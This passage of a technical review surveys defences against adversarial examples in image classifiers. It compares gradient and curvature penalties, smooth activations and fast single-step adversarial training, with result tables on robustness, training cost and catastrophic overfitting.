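Here d is the unit vector along the gradient, or along its sign for ℓ∞ attacks, and h is 0.01. The optimiser treats d as fixed, so it needs only ordinary backpropagation.

For a quadratic loss and d along the gradient, the fraction in brackets in this estimate equals ‖g‖ + ½h·dᵀHd, so the penalty also acts on curvature along d. The curvature term can be large in an undefended network. In Srinivas and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-100 network, it could reach about 30 on the pixel scale, which is more than that network's average gradient norm.

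Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. The table gives accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
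| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Training with the penalty took half as long as adversarial training, but the network adversarially trained at 2/255 was more accurate in every test. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took 34 hours to train with the penalty on four graphics cards, compared with 20 for ordinary training. The correct class was among the network's top five for 47% of images at 2/255, up from 10%, but for only 4% at 8/255. The team did not train an adversarial network on ImageNet, so the belief that gradient penalties were inferior persisted.

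### A gradient penalty on a vision transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba revisited the question in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They started with a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, that had already gone through ordinary training on ImageNet. They then minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and ε‖g‖₁, with ε set to 4/255. The loss had a weight of 0.8 and the penalty 1.2, so the penalty counted 1.5 times as much relative to the loss as it would in the exact formula for a linear loss. They calculated the penalty by double backpropagation on unaltered images only.

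For comparison, they trained the same architecture on three-step PGD examples, following the recipe used for the most robust ImageNet networks at the time. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
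| Adversarial (PGD, 3 steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's adversarial accuracy, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 increased adversarial accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Adversarial training led by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The last doubling of the budget nearly quadrupled the gap, as expected if the gap came from the second-order term that the penalty omits. But accuracy doesn't have to follow the Taylor expansion, and the adversarially trained network might have done better at the smaller budgets if it had been trained at them. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255, where both networks had lost nearly all their accuracy.

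Ordinary training takes two passes through the network per batch, and three-step adversarial training takes eight. The gradient penalty takes five because the weight update must also differentiate through the calculation of g. On eight V100 graphics cards, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the gradient penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training.

There is little sign of gradient masking. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were weaker than direct PGD, leaving accuracy at 63.6% rather than 54%.

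This is much better than the outcome for SOAR, whose penalty vanishes when the network is confident. A first-order penalty can also vanish this way, as FOAR's does. The training recipe may have prevented this by blending pairs of images and softening their labels, so that higher confidence did not keep lowering the ordinary loss. That explanation is a guess, since the recipe for both methods included softened labels.

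The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. At 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with the gradient penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained version reached 69.8% and 42.1%. The AutoAttack gap is small partly because the adversarially trained baseline is poor, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached 46.95% with ten-step adversarial training on the same architecture.

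### Replacing ReLU in a ResNet-50

Earlier gradient penalties were mathematically almost the same as theirs, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked to the architecture to explain the difference in results. They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with a smooth function, either GELU or SiLU (also called Swish). GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input. The replacement reduced accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned all the networks, including the ReLU one, for three epochs. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with the gradient penalty or on three-step PGD examples.

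| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised adversarial accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The clean accuracy of the ReLU network trained with the gradient penalty also collapsed, so its lower adversarial accuracy reflects a failure to train rather than attacks fooling an accurate network with small gradients.

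#### What a gradient at one point can reveal

The gradient at x is informative about an attack only if it changes slowly between x and the attacked image. A smooth activation helps because, with ReLU, a gradient penalty can miss a steep rise in the loss near x. Suppose that a model has one input and its loss is flat up to 0.1, then rises with a slope of 10 because a ReLU unit switches on there. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the penalty is also zero, and a small change to the unit's threshold leaves it at zero.

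Softplus smooths this kink. For an input t and sharpness a, it is log(1 + eᵃᵗ)/a, which approaches ReLU as a grows. The slope far beyond the threshold is 10 in every row of the next table.

| Activation | Slope of the loss at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 |
| Softplus, a = 100 | 0.0005 |
| Softplus, a = 20 | 1.2 |
| Softplus, a = 10 | 2.7 |

With a = 20, the steep part of the loss affects the penalty at x, which can push that part further away or make it less steep. With a = 100, the function is still smooth, but the transition is too narrow to affect the penalty at x. The transition must therefore be wide compared with the distance an attacker moves, which formal smoothness does not guarantee.

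ReLU also makes the gradient penalty harder to minimise. At a given image, each unit is either on or off, and the input gradient depends on which units are on. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* shows that switching a single unit changes the network's local linear map abruptly, by a rank-one matrix. The penalty's derivative with respect to the weights leaves out this switching, so a weight update that should lower the penalty can raise it by switching units. Smooth activations change gradually, so the derivative includes the effect of those changes.

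Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results show that a ReLU network can still benefit from a gradient penalty. Srinivas and colleagues also successfully used one to train softplus networks with a sharpness of 1,000, which are almost ReLU networks. The failure on ImageNet occurred with a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that performance could crash even on smooth networks unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low initial learning rate.

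The Householder method penalises the network's response along directions derived from the activation pattern, without using input gradients. On MNIST, it matched 40-step adversarial training for ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and three-step training up to 2%. It fell behind for larger perturbations, as expected of a penalty that depends only on the linear region around x.

### What the gradient penalty does to curvature

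Although the penalty contains no Hessian, it reduced curvature about as much as adversarial training did. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured their three Swin-B networks at unaltered ImageNet images. The last column gives the mean squared linearity error at random points within the budget.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | About 1,000,000 | 0.0036 |
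| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.000019 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.000008 |

Some reduction in the Hessian was expected, because its Gauss-Newton part is quadratic in the logit derivatives. The gradient norm fell by a factor of about 90, so this part alone might fall by a factor of about 9,000. The measured reduction was far larger, but its size is uncertain because the values averaged for the ordinary network vary so much between images.

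On unaltered images, the gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks had gradients and curvature of almost the same size, yet the adversarially trained one was 4.5 points more robust. Along the path of a five-step PGD attack, the gradient-penalised network's curvature rose faster, and its gradient and loss also became larger. An extra Hessian penalty at the unaltered images would therefore have little left to reduce, and the remaining weakness lies at points where neither penalty is applied.

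Applying the gradient penalty to attacked images closed the gap with adversarial training. After one epoch of fine-tuning from the adversarially trained network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training alone. However, this method brings the attack back into training, and most of the robustness came from the initial network. Adding Gaussian noise to the images instead required no attack but raised accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%.

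### Smooth activations in adversarial training

In a network with one hidden layer, the link between the activation function and curvature is explicit. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write the output as w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. Its Hessian is

$$W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

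where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If σ″ is small everywhere, the network itself adds little curvature. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, activation functions with larger second derivatives did produce larger input-Hessian eigenvalues.

However, lower curvature did not make those networks more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best checkpoint with ReLU reached 51.06% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 50.15% for GELU and 49.41% for SiLU, which has the lowest curvature of the three. Lower curvature did reduce overfitting. At the end of training, accuracy was 33 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images with ReLU, but only 7 points higher with SiLU.

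Smooth activations helped much more in an experiment with a weaker training attack. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step PGD at 4/255. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. The gain in the later comparison with three-step training was only 1.8 points, but that experiment also used a different recipe and AutoAttack.

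Xie and colleagues also separated the effect of better gradients from the effect of a smooth network. They kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the derivative of a smooth function to calculate gradients, both for the attack and for the weight updates. This raised accuracy from 33.0% to 36.9%. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well raised it to 38.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from more useful gradients during training, while the network's outputs were still piecewise linear.

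#### The range from 4 to 10

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation's curvature over a much wider range, using softplus, Swish and a third related function, each with adjustable sharpness. The largest second derivative is a/4 for softplus with sharpness a, and a/2 for Swish. Robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, across two architectures, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three forms of adversarial training.

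A ResNet-18 using a version of Swish with a largest second derivative of 7 reached 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ReLU reached 51.37%, GELU 51.69% and ordinary Swish, whose largest second derivative is 0.5, 48.08%. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little, but the peak recurred across their experiments. The best range for the second derivative also depends on the scale of the activation's inputs. A softplus of sharpness a gives the same output as one of sharpness 1 if its input is multiplied by a and its output divided by a.

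This result contradicts the rule that flatter is better, since activations with too little curvature limit what the network can represent. But it provides little direct evidence about the input Hessian. Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which was lowest in the same range. They measured that curvature on networks without adversarial training, so it may not explain the robustness of adversarially trained ones.

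### Building low curvature into the architecture

Srinivas and colleagues controlled curvature without differentiating through the Hessian or even the input gradient. The idea is easiest to see with two layers that each have one input and one output. If f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), applying the chain rule twice and dividing by f′ gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_1''}{f_1'} + \frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1'$$

The whole network's curvature relative to its slope is thus a sum of contributions from each layer, and steep early layers amplify the contributions of later ones. The team proved a similar upper bound for real networks. This bound does not depend on the data, so training can lower it by penalising a few numbers per layer.

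Their networks use a shifted softplus that passes through the origin. It approaches ReLU at high sharpness and the line x/2 at low sharpness. Each layer learns its own sharpness, which the objective penalises. The convolutional and fully connected layers cannot lengthen any vector, and a further penalty limits how much the normalisation layers can amplify their inputs.

An epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for an ordinary network, 270 with a gradient penalty, and 500 with either CURE or three-step adversarial training. The low-curvature design therefore achieved a large reduction in the Hessian norm cheaply. On CIFAR-100, though, it added little robustness at any ℓ2 budget:

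| Training | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 37.6% | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 60.9% | 38.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 61.2% | 39.7% | 25.6% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 71.9% | 61.1% | 49.2% | 38.1% |
| Both together | 72.7% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 72.8% | 64.7% | 54.8% | 45.0% |

The softplus network with weight decay is a second, independent test of low curvature alone. Its Hessian norm was less than a fifth of the ordinary network's, its gradient norm hardly changed, and it gained less than one point at every budget. The gradient penalty gained between 12 and 26 points, and combining it with the low-curvature design came within 2.3 points of adversarial training.

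### Lowering curvature through training dynamics

The learning rate can also change input curvature, without a penalty or a new architecture. A high learning rate tends to steer training towards flat regions of weight space. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves that, under several assumptions about the network and its training, this also lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

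That study concerns the stability of explanations rather than the correctness of predictions under attack. An attribution method marks the pixels that most influence a prediction, often using the input gradient, and an attacker may try to change this explanation without changing the prediction. The study measures how far an attack can turn the direction of the attribution, on a scale from 0 to about 2. For a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a small dataset of ImageNet photographs, this sensitivity averaged 0.61 with ordinary training, 0.10 with a high learning rate, 0.11 with a gradient penalty and 0.21 with adversarial training. The high learning rate also raised clean accuracy from 77% to 83%, without adding computation per update.

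Stable explanations do not imply robust predictions. The measure of attribution stability ignores the gradient's length, so a model whose loss is linear but very steep can have perfectly stable attributions and still be easy to attack. Flattening the loss in weight space is not a dependable way to reduce input curvature either, since sharpness-aware minimisation barely changed it in the Higgs-boson networks of Rothen and colleagues.

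In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks smoother and improved their robustness by up to 28% against attackers who repeatedly query the network. But lower learning rates improved robustness by up to 64% against attackers who transfer examples from a network of their own. The likely reason is that smooth networks tend to have similar gradients, so an example that fools one often fools another. Low curvature can therefore protect a network from query attacks while making it more vulnerable to transferred examples.

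### Is curvature the driving cause?

These experiments suggest that low curvature at x does not independently cause robustness. Cutting the Hessian norm by a factor of five or six had almost no effect on robustness when the gradient norm stayed the same. Penalising the gradient norm alone produced most of the robustness of adversarial training, and it also lowered the curvature. CURE's success is consistent with this, because it reduced the gradient norm of Srinivas and colleagues' networks as much as their gradient penalty did.

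Curvature still matters because it determines how far from x a small slope stays small. This explains why adding the low-curvature design to a gradient penalty helped more at larger budgets. It may also explain the remaining gap on ImageNet, where the two robust networks differ mainly in how their loss behaves away from x. Neither result fully isolates curvature, because the low-curvature design also changes other properties of the network.

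The case for an explicit Hessian term at unaltered images is therefore weak for networks with smooth activations. A more direct test would add one to a strong gradient penalty on a modern vision transformer, but no such test seems to have been published. The measurements on Swin-B suggest that a Hessian term would help more if it applied across the whole perturbation region, as the linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues does.

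## Training cost and the competition from single-step adversarial training

A curvature penalty that gives slightly less robustness than adversarial training could still be useful if it needed much less compute. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that CURE does. By their count, the penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes around ten, and CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning. However, their count leaves out part of the computation, and adversarial training now needs much less compute than it did then.

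### Counting passes through the network

Ordinary training takes two passes of a batch through the network per update, one forward and one backward. Each PGD step also takes two passes, as does the weight update on the resulting adversarial examples, so adversarial training takes 2k + 2 passes with k attack steps and four with a single step.

CURE computes the input gradients at x and x + hz, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. It then differentiates the squared difference between these gradients with respect to the weights by backpropagating through all four passes. This adds about four more, for a total of about eight passes per update.

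Based on the number of passes, an epoch of CURE should take four times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, it took slightly longer than that, five times as long, as did an epoch of three-step adversarial training, which also needs eight passes.

| Training | Passes per update | Relative to CURE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.25 |
| Single-step adversarial | 4 | 0.5 |
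| PGD, 2 steps | 6 | 0.75 |
| CURE (estimate) | 8 | 1 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 10 | 1.25 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 22 | 2.75 |
| PGD, 30 steps | 62 | 7.75 |

CURE takes much less computation than 30-step adversarial training. Qin and colleagues used 30-step training as the baseline for their linearity penalty, which took 7 hours instead of 36. But they also found that steps beyond the fourth add very little robustness, and CURE takes only a fifth less computation than four-step training. It takes twice as much computation as single-step training.

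Two-step adversarial training also takes fewer passes than CURE. It failed completely in Qin and colleagues' experiments, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion made it work on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a different training schedule and attack steps half the size of the budget. Their network was more robust than the one Qin and colleagues trained with a two-step linearity search.

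### Savings from short fine-tuning

The rest of CURE's advantage comes from shorter training. CURE trains for 20 epochs at eight passes each, or 160 passes over the training data, while 100 epochs of ten-step PGD take 2,200. The penalty accounts for a factor of 2.75 in this nearly fourteenfold saving, and the shorter training accounts for a factor of five.

Adversarial training can be shortened too. In the CURE experiments, 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, run to measure changes in curvature, also produced a robust network. With ten-step PGD, 20 epochs would take 440 passes. CURE's total also assumes an already trained ordinary network. Without one, 100 epochs of ordinary training add 200 passes.

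Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their networks from scratch in 30 epochs, which took 660 passes for ten-step PGD and 120 for single-step training, fewer than CURE's fine-tuning alone. On a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, ten-step training reached 50.5% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Single-step training with a random start, which they stopped before its robustness could collapse, reached 45.6%. The CURE ResNet-18 reached 36.3% under a weaker twenty-step attack.

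### Free and fast adversarial training

Two proposals had reduced the computation needed for adversarial training to this level. Shafahi and colleagues introduced free adversarial training in 2019. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input, so their method uses each one to update both the weights and the perturbation. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, which lets the perturbation build up. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training, but the method may need more epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to use 96 epochs instead of 30 to get comparable results with it.

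In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter revived FGSM training under the name fast adversarial training. For each image, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation η, with each entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to η, where α is usually 1.25ε.
4. Clip the result to the budget, and update the weights on the perturbed image.

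Croce and Hein tested published networks from both teams on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack's targeted APGD attack left the free network with 41.64% accuracy and the fast one with 43.22%, compared with 38.50% for the larger CURE network, a WideResNet-28×10. The free network was somewhat larger than that, a WideResNet-34×10, but the fast one was only a PreActResNet-18. The CURE network closest in size to the fast one had 33.70% accuracy, almost ten points less, although CURE takes about twice as much work per update.

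### The collapse of single-step training

A serious weakness of single-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the attack it trains on. In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs with plain FGSM at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single epoch, around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM would have suggested that the network had become much more robust.

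The loss also became sharply non-linear during that epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at x and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. The cosine equals 1 if the loss is linear. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients ended up almost perpendicular. Before the collapse, PGD had never raised the average loss more than 5% above what FGSM reached. Afterwards, FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, and training on its examples no longer made the network more resistant to them.

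The same team reproduced this failure in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters. After the collapse, one filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel-level noise. The amplified noise switches many ReLU units on or off, which changes the input gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The team could not find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

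#### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start prevents the collapse by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting ten-step PGD to perturbations that change every pixel value by the full budget, as FGSM does. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD, so variety was not essential.

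They propose instead that the random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter. Part of the gradient step cancels the random start, and clipping removes more. For inputs with d entries, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

At α = 1.25ε this equals 0.79dε², compared with dε² always for plain FGSM. The second-order term of the loss grows with the squared length, so it shrinks by about a fifth and FGSM's linear approximation becomes more accurate. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work equally well. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

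The random start, which shortens the perturbation slightly, raised the largest budget at which FGSM training did not collapse from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255. Free adversarial training and two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so it needs no stabiliser there at the usual budgets.

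### GradAlign

If non-linearity causes the collapse, a curvature penalty should prevent it. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, trains on FGSM examples and adds a penalty for gradients that point in different directions:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The random perturbation η has entries between −ε and ε. The penalty in this method keeps the loss close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the worst perturbation. Training on those perturbations makes the network robust, so the penalty does not replace adversarial examples.

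The connection with the Hessian norm follows from a short calculation. For a small η, the gradient at x + η is about g + Hη. The part of Hη that is parallel to g changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so only the perpendicular part counts. Each entry of η has variance ε²/3, and averaging over η gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big] \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\|H\|_F^2-\|H\hat g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

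where ĝ is the unit vector along the gradient. GradAlign therefore penalises the squared Frobenius norm of H, minus the part that belongs to the gradient direction, relative to the squared slope.

CURE penalises almost the opposite part of the curvature from GradAlign, since it measures how the gradient changes in the direction of its own sign vector. In a two-class ReLU network, all the curvature within one linear region comes from the softmax and lies along the gradient g, so GradAlign's penalty there is exactly zero. The penalty responds only to kinks at the borders between regions. GradAlign also ignores the length of the gradient, so a network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking its gradients, as it can with CURE. A steep linear loss has no GradAlign penalty, which is why the method needs adversarial examples to provide robustness.

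FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 in five runs at each perturbation budget up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Its clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD. It also did not collapse when training ran for 200 epochs, though robustness declined slightly after the first 30. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD prevented collapse at 16/255 as well.

The penalty removes much of the speed advantage that motivated single-step training. It requires double backpropagation, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. This roughly matches the number of forward and backward passes. FGSM training takes four, the gradient at x + η adds two, and differentiating the penalty adds about four, for a total of about ten, or 2.5 times as many.

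### ELLE

ELLE, the linearity penalty of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids double backpropagation by using only values of the loss. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random point between them, and compares the loss at the middle point with a linear interpolation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell((1-s)a+sb)-(1-s)\,\ell(a)-s\,\ell(b)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here s is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty takes three forward passes, and the weight update backpropagates through each once. For a quadratic loss, the error inside the square is −½s(1 − s)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a), so ELLE penalises curvature along random directions but not the slope.

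Like GradAlign, ELLE works best when added to FGSM training. On its own it gave little robustness in the SVHN experiment described earlier, probably because random directions can miss most of the curvature.

### Time and memory on the same network

Comparisons between papers mix the effects of the method with those of the architecture and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods and trained them all for 100 epochs with the same settings. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, training time and peak GPU memory, averaged over three runs.

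| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | Memory | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (FGSM, random start) | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB | 16.3% | 8,129 s |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB | 13.5% | 8,293 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB | 18.8% | 8,163 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB | 19.9% | 11,463 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 2,943 s | 2.50 GB | 18.8% | 19,270 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB | 17.9% | 35,944 s |
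| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB | 19.8% | 28,573 s |

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took only 20% less time than multi-step PGD, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer. N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise than fast training and no curvature penalty, was about as robust as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and took a third of the time. LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly surpassed it on Tiny-ImageNet. A curvature penalty can stabilise single-step training, but there are faster ways to do so.

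ELLE's average on CIFAR-10 combines very different runs. The standard deviation was 25 points, as one would expect from two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD the average was 50.7% and the standard deviation only 3.5 points, so the failed run must have looked robust under that attack. Pan and Yao chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD, so their selection rule could not detect the failure. ELLE was stable on Tiny-ImageNet.

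The benchmark does not include CURE, and there seems to be no published measurement of CURE's memory use. The closest comparison is GradAlign, which also differentiates through a comparison of two input gradients and needed 45% more memory than fast training on CIFAR-10. If CURE took twice as long per update as fast training, as the pass count suggests, 100 epochs would take about 3,800 seconds, roughly half as long as PGD but still longer than N-FGSM or LIET.

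### Second-order information in the attack

A method can also leave the loss surface alone and use curvature to choose a better attack step. *SORA*, by Teymourian and colleagues, takes this approach. Let p be the sign of the input gradient. For a quadratic loss, a step of size α changes the loss by

$$\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. If pᵀHp is negative, the loss rises at first and then falls, and the best step is −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). If it is zero or positive, the largest allowed step is best.

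In the earlier two-input example, where FGSM lowered the loss by 0.58, ‖g‖₁ = 1.1 and pᵀHp = −40. The best step is therefore 0.0275 instead of the full 0.2, and it raises the loss by 0.015. The shorter step prevents FGSM from overshooting, but the worst perturbation, which raises the loss by 0.98, lies in another direction.

Measuring pᵀHp needs no additional passes. If g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, then

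$$p^{\top}Hp \approx \frac{p^{\top}g'-\|g\|_1}{\alpha}$$

and the backward pass of the weight update can deliver g′ as a by-product. By then the attack on that batch is over, so SORA applies the information to the next batch. It keeps a running average of pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, from which it calculates a maximum step, and then draws a random step for every pixel value between zero and that maximum.

Teymourian and colleagues also use the cosine of the angle between g and g′ as a warning sign. By the same calculation as for GradAlign, this cosine falls when the curvature perpendicular to the gradient grows. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

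The method helped most on PathMNIST, a dataset of pathology tissue images. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a PreActResNet-18 on PathMNIST and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

SORA also had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM on both datasets. Without the adaptive step, its accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between pixel values lowered it by only 0.2 points. Step size therefore mattered far more than random variation, which agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding about random starts. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout training, so curvature information made little difference.

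*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* had already combined a linearity penalty with a scaled step, on the grounds that FGSM's fixed step size is the main cause of the collapse. SORA's results support this view. They also suggest that downward curvature, which is left out of the bounds on the distance to an adversarial example, matters for single-step training.

### Does non-linearity cause the collapse?

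The drop in linearity during the collapse is weak evidence on its own that non-linearity causes the collapse. If PGD finds harmful perturbations that FGSM misses, the loss cannot be close to linear within the perturbation budget, so every such collapse must involve non-linearity, whatever its cause. Experiments that change the curvature and measurements of what changes first are more informative.

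A more recent experiment casts doubt on the suggestion from GradAlign's results that keeping the loss linear is enough to prevent the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with GradAlign at 16/255 and ended with 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD in all three runs. The best checkpoint before the collapse had 33.1%. A different penalty weight or schedule may explain why the original GradAlign experiments showed no collapse at this budget, but at the least, GradAlign does not reliably prevent collapse without tuning. Experiments in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* had already suggested that high linearity is not necessary either.

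#### Hidden triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a small trigger pattern planted in its training images. They argue that after the collapse, FGSM perturbations carry a pattern that identifies the correct class. The network can use this pattern to classify the image instead of resisting the perturbation, which would explain why it is sometimes more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images.

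To test this idea, they added a term that discourages perturbations from sharing a pattern within each class. At 16/255, the final accuracy of fast training under ten-step PGD was 0% without the term and 34.0% with it. They also noticed that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 36.2% accuracy, whereas ordinary ℓ2 regularisation of the weights did not prevent it.

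Neither remedy penalises input curvature, so single-step training can be kept stable without controlling curvature explicitly. Curvature may still matter, because a network that uses FGSM perturbations to identify labels must respond to them very differently from nearby points, which makes the loss non-linear. This use of the perturbations may explain why the loss becomes more curved during training, and the curvature may explain why the attack then fails.

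*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the collapse as the network forgetting almost all the cross-class features it had learned, which are features that several classes share. The evidence comes from comparing networks before and after the collapse, so the forgetting could be a consequence of lost robustness.

#### Drifting weights

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* looks for the cause of catastrophic overfitting in the model's weights. It compares the current weights with their running average every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checks, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

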